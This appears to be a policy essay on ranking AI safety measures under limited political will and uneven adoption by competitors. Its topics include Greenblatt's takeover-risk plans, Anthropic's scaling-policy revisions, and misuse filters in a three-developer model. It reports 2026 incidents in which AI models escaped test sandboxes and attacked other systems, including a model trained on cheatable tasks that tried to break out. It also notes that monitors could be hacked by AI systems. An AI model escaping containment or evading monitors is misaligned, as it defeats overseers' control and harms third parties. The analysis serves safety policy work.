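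(0.60 − 0.25) × 0.80 × 1 = 0.28

If the developer would never take the larger measure unprompted and anyone can check whether it has, as with postponing a release, the measure stays at 0.3 and moves slightly ahead. Advisers who focus on the requests most likely to succeed can miss this, because those requests are often for things the developer would have done anyway.

A developer may fail to fully implement even a measure it wants. For example, Anthropic's biology filters failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web. A developer that wanted only the credit for having filters could leave much larger gaps. Someone asking for a filter should also ask for a routine check that sends a harmless test request through every route to the model. This check would take very little effort and could have exposed Anthropic's gap within days.

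Redwood Research favours measures that still work when a company is not very sincere about them. This is one reason it works on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if the model tries to get around them. Outsiders can test such safeguards by attacking them, but have no comparable test of whether a model's aims are good. A reader of the post objected that the monitors used for control are software that an AI system could hack. If so, outside tests of the monitors will go out of date as models get better at hacking, so advisers should ask for repeated tests.

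### Plans for different amounts of political will

The measures a developer will accept also depend on the support for safety around it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) matches safety work to the available political will and lead time. Lead time is how long a project can slow down for safety before a less careful competitor overtakes it.

| Plan | Who supports safety work | What the work can draw on |
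|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power |

In a fifth case, Plan E, almost nobody is working on the problem, so the main task is to create political will. Greenblatt judges the risk of an AI takeover to be 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. If these figures are roughly right, a campaign that made Plan A 1 percentage point more likely and Plan E 1 point less likely would reduce the risk of takeover by 0.68 percentage points. Greenblatt nonetheless concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where a company's staff and leaders have the most influence.

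An adviser rarely knows which plan will apply. The table below uses invented figures to compare how many points of risk two measures would remove.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of the plan | 5% | 10% | 30% | 55% | |
| Long research programme on provably safe AI | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Monitoring the developer's own agents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.73 |

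Monitoring comes first because it is useful under every plan. But the order could easily change. If Plan A had a 12 percent chance and Plan D 48 percent, the two measures would be about equal. People who think international cooperation is unlikely can still have good reason to fund research that would need it, if they put the chance of cooperation at one in eight rather than one in a hundred.

Measures that a few people can carry out with little money tend to stay useful across the plans. Examples include logging what AI agents do, checking their riskiest actions and running experiments that reveal bad behaviour. The experiments could also convince a company's leaders that the danger is real, which might move the company from Plan D to Plan C.

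Protecting model weights is essential to Plans B and C, because a six-month lead is useless if a competitor can steal the model. But it is probably infeasible under Plan D, because a small team can't change how every department handles its computers.

A developer also has to use its lead time at the right moment. Greenblatt and a co-author have since argued that a company following Plan C should normally save most of its lead until its AI systems can do much of the safety research, because each month of delay then produces more research. The company would have to keep increasingly capable systems under control until that point, so control measures need to come first. The two researchers think this plan could easily fail, and recommend it only for a company that cannot get more time.

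### Does asking for less make less possible?

Some critics object that political will is not fixed. If safety advocates ask only for what companies will accept today, companies and governments will conclude that nothing more is necessary, and stronger measures will become harder to win. Redwood Research's post raises a related worry, that taking the companies' perspective has led to too much thought about how to use weak influence well and too little about how to cause major changes.

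The usual reply is that asking for too much may achieve nothing. Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, says that advocates should seek the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". If a measure burdens a company heavily and adds little safety, he expects staff to follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose, and a wide range of people to turn against safety work in general. He also thinks governments are much more willing to require what companies already do, in which case a modest measure today could make a stronger law possible later.

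Recent laws provide evidence for both sides. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' voluntary safety policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which supports Karnofsky's view of how laws come about. But he accepts that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause, so asking developers for modest measures may have led only to weak laws.

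In the earlier example, the small request yields 0.6 points and the large measure is worth 3. Making the small request therefore does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of ever getting the large measure by more than 20 percentage points (3 × 0.2 = 0.6). That is impossible if the large measure has only a 10 percent chance to begin with, but it could happen if the measure had a real prospect of adoption within a few years. An adviser should therefore be most careful about settling for less when public opinion is already moving toward the large measure.

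### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

The pledge Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was an attempt to commit a developer to expensive measures in advance. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

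Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, credits the old policy with a partial success, the filters against weapons requests. Running them well required work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts Anthropic would have managed it without a public commitment. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Karnofsky thinks the policy distorted security priorities. Staff concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how much data can leave the company's network, and he worries that they neglected many smaller weaknesses. The next levels created a worse problem because they seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, possibly within two years. He saw no way to achieve that without something like a pause of several years. People at Anthropic therefore felt great pressure to conclude that their models had not reached those levels. Karnofsky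 doesn't believe they made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Anthropic's own records include a small example of a fixed rule working against its purpose. In 2024 the company finished a set of safety tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline because staff had spent the time improving the tests. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A change in May 2025 looks less innocent, because Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop in the same month that it first applied its stronger safeguards to a model. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but outsiders could no longer tell whether the company had met its original goal or changed it.

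In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credits the company for announcing the change before the pledge came into play. Other critics report that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and say that if the pledge depended on what competitors did, Anthropic should have written that into it. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that earlier versions said the company might change key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

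Karnofsky concludes from the pressure he describes that a company will assess its models more honestly if a bad result does not force it to stop. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz cites a critic who took the same pressure as a sign that companies cannot govern themselves, which would mean that somebody else should do the assessing. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave AI safety to the companies, so the remaining disagreement is about what a company should promise until governments act.

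Part of the trouble was that one document had to serve as both a plan, which should change with circumstances, and a promise, which is useful to outsiders only if it stays the same. Redwood Research has published a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma that avoids this conflict because its author did not intend anyone to enforce it. The plan includes rules of thumb for dividing limited resources among safety goals.

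People who rank requests should discount any promise that takes effect only when keeping it would be extremely expensive. If a pledge to pause would remove 3 points of risk but the developer has a 10 percent chance of honouring it, the expected reduction is 0.3 points, however firmly the pledge is worded. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy, in April, that it can still pause if it wants to, but outsiders cannot rely on an optional pause.

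### The goals that replaced the pledge

The new policy relies on regular risk reports and on the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Karnofsky wanted the roadmap's goals to be ambitious but achievable, because he had seen staff work hardest towards targets they thought they could meet. The main penalty for missing one is embarrassment. By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had recorded these results:

| Goal | Result |
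|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | Completed almost three months early |
| Prototype of development under extreme security | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Checking that a model's outputs come from the right weights | Prototype running on real traffic |
| Better rules for keeping user data | Report completed, no further dated goal |
| Making models follow Claude's constitution, the document that describes how they should behave | Retired |

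This is a respectable record for eight months. Two of the goals were research problems, and Anthropic had said in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it was only moderately confident it could achieve the red-teaming goal. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged its own success. It counted the security prototype as broadly achieved even though staff had put other work ahead of the physical protections.

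The retired goal is the most interesting for a ranking. Under it, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. By the standard of marginal risk reduction, that was the right decision unless the review and the existing checks missed the same problems. Anthropic could test this by planting faulty examples in the data and counting how many each process finds.

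Retiring the goal left alignment as the only one of the roadmap's four main areas (security, safeguards, alignment and policy) without a target date. Alignment may be harder to turn into dated goals, but the roadmap is meant to get many departments working on what it lists, and they now have less reason to prioritize alignment.

Mowshowitz advises readers to treat the new policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Anthropic revised it four times in less than five months, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. At least one revision made the policy easier to verify. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

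### What developers did first after the incidents of 2026

The break-ins during security tests show which measures a developer adopts when it suddenly has a strong reason to act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says that the company dealt with containment and monitoring first. It had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which a partner had set up wrongly.

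Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. During the pause it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It also asked partners to check before every test that the environment has no internet access, and to tell the model explicitly what it may not do. For several weeks it stopped training models on the riskier practice tasks.

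These measures were quick and relatively cheap, and each addressed a known failure, so a ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost would probably have put them first too. They were also easy to explain to a worried public. We therefore can't tell from the choice whether Anthropic was trading safety against cost or trying to satisfy the public.

Anthropic made its larger changes before the incidents. In April it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move of the engineers as part of the response, but Anthropic says that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. The April effort was far bigger than anything the company did in August, but it still missed the weak point, because Anthropic had protected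 its own systems and paid too little attention to tests, especially those that partners ran.

Anthropic also looked for the cause of the models' behaviour by training a model on 80 practice tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. Faulty practice tasks are therefore a plausible cause, and in spring the company had already found problems in more than 10 percent of those it was using. But the experiment used a concentrated set of bad tasks, so it doesn't measure how much safer a normal model would become if the company removed the last few. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour, and added a test in which the model faces a task with no permitted solution.

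OpenAI's incident was different, because its models escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI also announced plans for better security around such models, ITPro reported. It brought in outsiders sooner than Anthropic did, and had already published a review of its incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, when Anthropic said it was planning its own review with METR. An outside review makes it much harder for a company to adopt the other measures in name only, though it does nothing to contain a model.

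The timing of a request can greatly affect whether a developer accepts it. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The review would have been just as useful in May, and cost was clearly not the obstacle. If an incident raises a measure's chance of adoption from 10 to 60 percent for a few weeks, a request worth 0.3 points becomes worth 1.8, so advisers should write their best requests before the next incident.

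In October Anthropic added two policy goals to its roadmap. One was a proposal, due on December 15, on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The other was a framework, due in January 2027, for controlling the pace of AI development. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, but the article is thin evidence because it is an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation and listed the company's voluntary actions. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

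## How does the ranking change when other developers do not adopt the measures?

Some measures protect people whatever a developer's competitors do, but others achieve almost nothing if even one competitor refuses to adopt them, because anyone who wants to do harm can use that competitor's model instead. A developer that ignores this difference can rank its measures in the wrong order.

### Planning for a world in which others don't cooperate

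In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished strict from partial compliance. Under strict compliance, everyone follows the rules, and the question is which rules would be best. Under partial compliance, some people break them, and the rest must decide how to respond, for example through punishment or civil disobedience. Rawls mostly assumed strict compliance because he thought people need a picture of a just society before they can deal properly with injustice.

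A strict-compliance ranking orders safety measures by the harm each would remove if every developer adopted it. This is sensible for drafting a treaty, but it can mislead a single developer. "The General Theory of Second Best" (Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, 1956) explains the general problem. If one condition of the best possible arrangement fails, meeting the others may no longer help and can even do harm.

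If a monopoly's factories pollute a river, the best arrangement would be competition together with a tax on pollution. If the government can't pass the tax, breaking up the monopoly may make things worse, because competing firms would produce more and so pollute more. A plan that is missing one part may still be useful, but somebody has to work out again what each remaining part would achieve without it.

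In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy examined whether people who do their share are morally required to make up for those who don't. He argued that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Critics reply with a case in which two people pass a pond where two children are drowning. If one person walks away, most of us think the other should save both children.

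Murphy limits how much people must sacrifice, and within that limit he expects them to do as much good as they can in the actual circumstances. For a developer, this would mean that competitors' refusal to adopt safety measures changes what it should spend its safety budget on, but gives it no reason to cut the budget. Murphy was also writing about duties to help, whereas a developer is responsible for harm that its own models do. People don't usually think that a duty to avoid harming others gets weaker when others neglect it.

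### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers of equal size serve one market. Attackers who misuse their models cause 100 units of harm a year, and accidents, such as wrong medical advice, cause another 100. Each developer accounts for a third of both. Two measures cost the same:

- A misuse filter stops 90 percent of attackers, but those it stops move to any developer without a filter.
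- An accident measure cuts harm to a developer's own users by 60 percent.

| Developers that adopt the measure | Misuse removed by filters | Accident harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 20 |
| Two | 0 | 40 |
| All three | 90 | 60 |

The ranking reverses when only one of the three developers will act. That developer should choose the accident measure, whereas all three acting together should start with filters.

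The filters provide no benefit until the last developer adopts them. A developer that assesses its own filter in isolation will therefore give it a score of zero. The same problem arose with the logs and reviewers, which worked only together, but here the missing parts belong to other companies.

A developer usually doesn't know what its competitors will do. If it thinks both of the others will run filters with probability p, its own filter removes an expected 90p units, compared with 20 for the accident measure. The filter is better if p is more than 2/9, or about 22 percent, so a developer doesn't have to be confident that both competitors will run filters to put its own filter first.

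The size of a developer that refuses the measures matters much more for accidents than for misuse. Suppose the three developers had 45, 45 and 10 percent of the market, and the smallest refused both measures. The accident measure would still remove 54 of the possible 60 units, but the filters would remove nothing because every attacker could use the small developer's model.

The 90 units also depend on the three filters stopping the same people. If the filters failed independently and every attacker tried all three, about 27 percent would get through at least one, so the filters would remove only about 73 units.

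### When only some attackers switch

Real attackers won't all move to another model. Let s be the share of blocked attackers who do, and who succeed there. The first developer to adopt a filter blocks attackers responsible for 30 units of harm, and removes

30 × (1 − s)

| Share who switch | Removed by the first adopter | Removed by the second | Removed by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
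| 25% | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 90 |

A developer acting alone should put the filter ahead of the accident measure if fewer than a third of blocked attackers switch to another developer's model. Nobody has a good figure for this share, and one company can't measure it because it doesn't see where banned users go. Developers could learn more by comparing records of banned accounts.

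There are reasons to expect the share to be below 100 percent. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think switching is probably easy in most cases, but they point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, that attackers may not know which model would help them and may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one. Moving from a hosted service to a model that people run on their own computers can also take equipment and skill.

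The competitor's model may also be less useful to attackers. If half of the blocked attackers switch but are half as likely to succeed with the other model, the first filter removes 22.5 units instead of 15, and again beats the accident measure. A misuse filter therefore reduces risk most when the developer's model is well ahead of every unfiltered one. Its value falls as competitors catch up, so the developer should recalculate the ranking when someone releases a comparable model without safeguards.

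Some attackers may need two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues mention this as a reason a developer that drops its safeguards could add to the danger even though a competitor already has none. It is also a reason for a developer to adopt a filter when others do not, since blocking either model would stop an attack that needs both.

### Which measures work without competitors?

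Measures differ in who benefits from them and how far the benefit depends on other companies:

| Main effect of the measure | Examples | What one adopter achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm from the developer's own systems | Checking medical answers, keeping tests offline, monitoring internal agents | The full benefit for its own share of the harm |
| Blocks people who could go elsewhere | Weapons filters, identity checks, account bans | Little, unless other models are worse or harder to use |
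| Produces knowledge that others can use | Published safety research, incident reports, free testing tools | Possibly more than its own share of the harm |

A developer has no reason to wait for competitors before adopting measures in the first row. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to computing costs. This is expensive, but the monitoring is just as useful against OpenAI's own agents when competitors do not adopt it.

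By contrast, Google DeepMind writes that certain other safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them (quoted in Williams and colleagues).

Knowledge can be worth far more to the world than to the company that pays for it. If a developer discovers the accident measure through its own research and keeps the method secret, it removes 20 units of harm. If it publishes the method and each of the other developers then has a 50 percent chance of using it, the expected reduction is 40 units. A company that counts only its own users will miss half of this benefit. Incident reports can also help other developers, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own test records.

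Companies also have reasons to keep knowledge to themselves. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this acceleration. That analysis would help outsiders judge the danger, but it might also help competitors build stronger models.

Protection of model weights doesn't fit neatly in any row. A thief who wants the best model has to steal it from its developer, so that developer's security is valuable even if no other developer has any. But if several models are similar and a thief would accept any of them, he will steal the least protected one. Cooperation could also reduce the amount of security developers need. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that developers under a credible shared safety regime would not need to treat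 each other as threats to their weights.

### Competitors in company safety policies

Several companies' safety frameworks leave them room to respond when competitors are less careful. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published such frameworks for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitor-relative risk: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

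The six developers differ a good deal in how they treat other developers' models. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so its model can stay below the most serious threshold if similar models exist. Amazon asks whether a model gives substantially more help than public research and existing tools, which may or may not include competitors' models. Google DeepMind allows lower security for a model if others with similar abilities and weaker security are already public.

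OpenAI has the most explicit clause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from April 2025, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
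- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause, because its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether the safeguards on any highly capable model are sufficient. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was rewriting the document by August, so the clause may change.

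Anthropic had a similar clause until February 2026, when it reorganised its policy around the problem. Version 3.4 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, for instance, Anthropic plans, among other measures, to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to resist theft by most states.

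GovAI describes Anthropic's new policy as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from a lower level and promises more only if other companies do more or if it has a clear lead.

The division between measures Anthropic adopts alone and those it recommends for the industry only partly follows the difference between local and shared benefits. Logs protect against Anthropic's own systems, so it makes sense for the company to adopt them alone. But a strong argument that a developer's own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves would also be valuable whatever competitors did. For models that could automate research, Anthropic lists this argument only as an industry recommendation because of what the company would lose by waiting until it could make the argument.

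### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
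| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Conditional promises suit measures that work only if nearly every developer adopts them. In the three-developer example, one developer can promise to run a filter if the other two do. It doesn't have to run the filter while they refuse, and its promise assures them that their own filters won't be wasted.

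However, the second promise takes effect only once all the relevant competitors can already make a strong argument. If each of them made the same promise, they could all wait for each other indefinitely. They could avoid this by each promising to start on a fixed date, provided the others had signed the same promise.

The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. One test is whether AI has helped double the rate of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

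Even if she is right, neither promise is likely to force a delay soon. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which makes clear evidence of a safe lead hard to find. The second promise also doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless.

### Can a developer know what its competitors do?

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one both required the company to judge another developer's model and safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. A developer may overestimate a competitor's abilities because of the competitor's advertising, or miss safeguards that the competitor keeps secret. It also has a motive to make these mistakes, because they would save it money.

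Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. METR later spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, with a level of access to confidential data that no competitor gets. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

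How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the savings. Suppose one of the three developers drops its filter because it believes a competitor has none. If it is right, and all attackers would switch to that competitor anyway, dropping the filter adds no misuse. If both competitors do have filters, misuse rises by 90 units. A 10 percent chance of being wrong therefore adds 9 units of expected misuse. Spending the savings on the accident measure reduces risk by 20 units, so expected risk falls by 11 units overall, whereas it rises by 9 if the developer keeps the money.

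OpenAI's three conditions do not require it to put the resources it saves into another safety measure. Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement, because OpenAI could then change the order of its safety measures but not do less overall.

### Which risks can a competitor make redundant?

A competitor without a safeguard can make another developer's safeguard redundant only if the same people would otherwise have caused the same harm with the competitor's model. Williams and colleagues think this is often not the case. Harm from bad medical advice, or from a chatbot that helps someone attempt suicide, grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model.

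This objection has limited force against OpenAI's clause, which covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For weapons and cyberattacks, the company's reasoning may hold because attackers can switch to another developer's model. The reasoning looks much weaker for self-improving AI, because a competitor losing control of such a system doesn't make OpenAI's own system any less dangerous.

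Williams and colleagues give an example in which one unsafe model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, and two such models could double the risk. If the risks were independent, the total would be 1.99 percent. The total could be lower if both models failed in the same circumstances, and higher if escaped models helped each other.

They also warn that small changes can accumulate. Suppose each of three developers relaxes its safeguards four times a year, and each change adds half a percentage point of risk. Every developer can say that its latest change was minor, but the twelve changes together add 6 points in a year. A developer can even comply with a limit on each increase without slowing down, by making smaller changes more often.

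OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the less careful developer slows this process but doesn't prevent it. The promise doesn't specify how much stronger they must be, so one company with very weak safeguards could lead the others to weaken theirs almost to the same level.

A fixed baseline would help more, because it doesn't change when competitors become less safe. Anthropic already uses one in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, where it compares what an attacker could do with its model to what they could do if only the best models of 2023 were available.

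### Is a small part of a large risk acceptable?

Some critics reject competitor-relative risk as an excuse. They point out that there are only about three to ten leading AI developers. If the total risk of human extinction were 20 percent, each developer's equal share would be between 2 and 7 percent, far more than anyone would accept from a laboratory or a power station. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal crashes.

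One reply is that dividing the total risk by the number of developers overstates how much each one adds when the risk is very high. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80 percent chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90 percent chance of being unsafe. The total risk is about 89.3 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points, while dividing the total by three would attribute about 30 to it.

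The arithmetic is right, but it is a poor defence, because each of the three developers could truthfully say that it adds less than 3 points while together they create a risk of 89 percent. When the individual risks are small, dividing the total equally among the developers gives a good estimate of what each one adds. For example, three developers with independent risks of 1 percent create a total risk of about 2.97 percent, and each adds 0.98 points, almost a third.

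Courts have dealt with similar excuses. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting the worker there would have made no difference. In some countries, all five owners would still be liable.

Competitor-relative risk can therefore help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it is a bad test of whether to release a dangerous model at all.

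### When one developer slows down alone

Anthropic relies most on this kind of reasoning when discussing delay. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This second-best argument depends on an assumption about how AI catastrophes happen.

Suppose the leading developer's next model has a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company goes ahead now, and a 2 percent chance if it waits six months. A competitor three months behind has a model with a 6 percent chance. If the first such model determines the outcome for everyone, waiting raises the risk from 4 to 6 percent because the competitor finishes first. If each model adds its own risk, waiting lowers the total from about 9.8 to 7.9 percent.

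Even if the first model determines the entire outcome, a developer with a nine-month lead would be right to wait. The argument against waiting also depends on the competitor being more dangerous, which every developer can easily believe about the others.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks substantial given how close the leading companies are to each other.

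The delay combines two measures. It gives Anthropic time to protect the weights and improve training, which benefits the company whatever its competitors do. It could also slow progress across the industry, but any benefit from that depends on competitors slowing down too. The Indian Express reported that when Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown earlier in the year, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

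### Counting adoption that a developer causes

Until now the example has assumed that the three developers decide independently. But one company's adoption can make a measure cheaper for others, show that customers will accept it, or persuade a government to require it. The full effect of adopting a measure is then

own effect + (increase in the chance that others adopt it × effect of their adoption)

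Suppose that when one developer adopts a measure, a government makes it compulsory for the other two with probability q, and that they would otherwise refuse it. The accident measure then removes an expected 20 + 40q units, and the filter removes 90q. If q is 25 percent, the accident measure still removes more, 30 units compared with 22.5. The filter removes more only if q is above 40 percent. A developer that counts its influence on others when justifying one measure has to count it for the alternatives too.

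A developer should also count only the adoption that it causes, which is hard to establish. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, so Anthropic can't take credit for all 11 adoptions.

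A more recent case raises the same difficulty. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as a company's employees. On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's campaign may have encouraged this, but OpenAI had already brought METR in to review its agents' attack on Hugging Face and might have gone further without it.

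Developers can also copy each other's bad examples. Anthropic broadened its clause on competitors in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. The timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, but a developer that claims credit when its good ideas spread should also consider its responsibility when its bad ones do. GovAI worries that companies will use Anthropic's 2026 policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new risk reports.

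Influence is also the hardest benefit to check, so a developer can easily use it to justify almost anything. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a dispute between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, whose complaints included Anthropic's enormous purchases of computing power and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would override parts of state AI laws. Amodei answered with decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict biology filters and its support for export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks the bill was not clearly better than no bill. If he is right, Anthropic's influence on the law could have removed safeguards that other developers would otherwise have had to adopt.

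A good law would still do more than any single company's example, because it could require even the last holdout to adopt a filter. Amodei's proposals would let regulators block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. But an American law would not bind developers elsewhere. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months in general. If Chinese developers released equally capable models without filters, attackers would have to wait about that long for each new ability. The benefit of a misuse filter would then be the harm it prevented in those months, plus whatever defenders achieved with the extra time.
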